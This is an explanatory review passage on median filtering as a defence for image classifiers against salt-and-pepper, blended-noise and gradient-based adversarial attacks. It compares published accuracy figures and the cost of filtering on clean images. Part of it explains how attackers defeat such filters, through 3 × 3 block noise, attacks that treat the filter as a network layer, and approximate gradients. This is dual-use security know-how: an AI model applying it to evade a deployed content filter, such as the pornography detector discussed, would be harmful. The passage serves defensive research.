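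The L2 attack fits this pattern less well, because it also changes a large share of the pixels. Filtering still works against it, and *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) suggests this is because the attack changes the picture as little as possible, which leaves no margin for any disturbance. Both noise attacks have the same weakness, since they too stop at the first changed label. A filter may therefore succeed against them partly by moving the image slightly back across the decision boundary, without removing all the noise.

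The 2 × 2 window in the table would be a poor choice against salt-and-pepper noise. Four values have no single middle one, so Xu, Evans and Qi take the larger of the two middle values. Two white pixels out of four are then enough to turn the output white. On a flat grey area with a noise density of 14.25%, this filter would leave 2.9% of pixels black or white, about 80 times as many as a 3 × 3 median would. At a density of 35%, it would leave 16%.

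Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, report a single figure for median filtering: 35.7% of attacked pictures kept their original label. The classifier sorted images of broken bones into ten types of fracture. The figure is the average over six attacks, and the separate results are far apart:

| Attack | Original label after median filtering |
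|---|---|
| FGSM | 1% |
| BIM | 1% |
| DeepFool | 9% |
| SimBA (score-based) | 34% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 71% |
| Pixel (a few pixels) | 98% |

None of the six attacks uses random noise, so 35.7% isn't an estimate for salt-and-pepper or blended noise. The result for the Pixel attack is the most relevant to salt-and-pepper noise. It also shows that a filter can restore the label without restoring the picture. The mean difference from the original was 0.0003 before filtering and 0.0047 afterwards, so the filter changed the picture about 15 times as much as the attack had.

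A median filter also took fourth place among the defences in a 2017 contest, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes. Yerkebulan Berdibekov put a 2 × 2 median in front of several adversarially trained networks and averaged their answers. In his own tests, attacks could change each value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. These are error rates on attacked pictures:

| Classifier | Attack made on | No filter | Median filter |
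|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary training | nine mixed networks | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | the same four networks | 100% | 39.4% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | nine mixed networks | 99.4% | 43.1% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |

The filter hardly helped the ordinary network, and Berdibekov speculated that it doesn't remove the perturbation. It helped a great deal against attacks made using the defending networks without the filter, but made things slightly worse against attacks made using other networks. The filter seems mainly to have disrupted how closely a perturbation matched the network it was made for. Random noise isn't made for a particular network, so these results apply only partly to the noise attacks.

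### The cost on clean pictures

A median filter removes small real details as well as specks. A white line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window, so the filter deletes it. The window centered on the corner pixel of a white square contains only four white pixels, including the corner itself, so the filter rounds the corners.

In tests by Xu, Evans and Qi, a 2 × 2 median filter lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet. A 3 × 3 median filter lowered it by 7.6 points on ImageNet but only half a point on MNIST, whose digits have thick, simple strokes. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large for such a small window because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so an important detail may be just two or three pixels across.

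Berdibekov states that median filtering does not harm accuracy on clean pictures, but he reports error rates only for attacked ones, so the measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are better evidence. Li, Ji and colleagues also say that both filters reduce the detectors' accuracy to some extent. They give no figure, but one of their results suggests that the loss can be considerable. Turning pornographic pictures grey never fooled Alibaba's detector without a filter, but 22% of the grey pictures got past it after either filter was applied. The median filter also raised the success rate of Gaussian noise against that detector from 3% to 42%.

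Filtering every picture is not worthwhile for a service that receives few noisy ones, because it loses four correct answers in every hundred clean pictures. The service could instead filter only pictures with many isolated black and white pixels, which are easy to count. A switching filter is similarly selective within a single picture, changing only the pixels it classifies as specks. Blended noise has no such simple sign, but a program could still measure how much neighbouring pixels differ.

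### Attacks that include the filter

Once a service installs a filter, the label depends on the filtered picture, but the attacker still sends in a picture and reads a label. The salt-and-pepper search still raises the density and the blended search still raises ε, without any change for the filter. The filter affects only how much noise the search ends up with.

That effect can be large for salt-and-pepper noise. The attacker needs a density of about 55% to leave 14.25% of a flat grey area black or white after a 3 × 3 median. On the mid-grey picture, this raises the L2 size from about 73 to about 144. The estimate is rough, since surviving specks tend to clump and damage to edges might change the label sooner. A density of 55% may also hide what the picture shows, in which case the attack fails even if the label changes. For blended noise, the median only halves the random part, so an attacker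 who relies on that part needs at most about twice the ε. An attacker who relies on lost contrast may not need a larger ε.

An attacker who knows about a 3 × 3 median filter can defeat it with noise in blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, which works better than adding more noise. The filter removes only the four corners of an isolated white block. Block noise needs no gradients and only a small change to the program. Neither of the standard attacks includes it, so tests with them will tend to overstate how well a median filter works. In the 2017 contest, competing teams did the equivalent with computed perturbations, making smooth ones that survived spatial filters and fooled such defences as often as 50–60% of the time.

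With full access to the model, the filter offers almost no protection. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the median filter as one more layer of the network and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the whole. The attack succeeded on every picture. The average L2 sizes it needed were:

| Data and filter | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
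| MNIST, 3 × 3 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 0.61 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 0.205 | 0.214 |

Only the smallest window on MNIST made the attack harder. The 5 × 5 window made it much easier, probably because it erases so much of a 28 × 28 digit that little evidence remains for the right label. A bigger window removes more specks but can bring the decision boundary closer to the clean picture.

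Filters can be vulnerable even when a gradient can't pass through them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested two more elaborate filters, one that smooths a picture while keeping its main edges and one that rebuilds it from patches of other images. Both are random and have no usable gradient. The attack substituted an approximate gradient and averaged over the randomness, and accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that the defence's designers had considered. The two noise attacks don't use gradients, so they don't need this workaround.

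Xu, Evans and Qi advised against using a filter alone. They proposed running the classifier on the picture with and without filtering, and rejecting the picture if the two sets of scores differ too much. Combined with reducing the number of brightness levels, this detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on around 5% of clean pictures. He et al. then defeated the combined detector too, by making perturbations that give similar scores with and without filtering. Random noise is not optimized to keep the scores similar. The detector would reject a salt-and-pepper picture that fools the classifier only until a median filter removes the specks, but it could miss a blended picture if both versions get the same wrong label.

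*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* suggests pairing a filter with random noise that the defender adds. The two stop different attacks. A finely tuned perturbation that survives the filter tends to sit in a small region of wrong labels, and a little added noise moves the image out of that region. A perturbation surrounded by a broad region of wrong labels survives the added noise, but it usually lies far from natural images, where the filter works best. Salt-and-pepper noise is of the second kind, so the filter would have to provide most of the defense against it. The added noise would still hamper an attacker's search, because the same image could get different labels on different queries.
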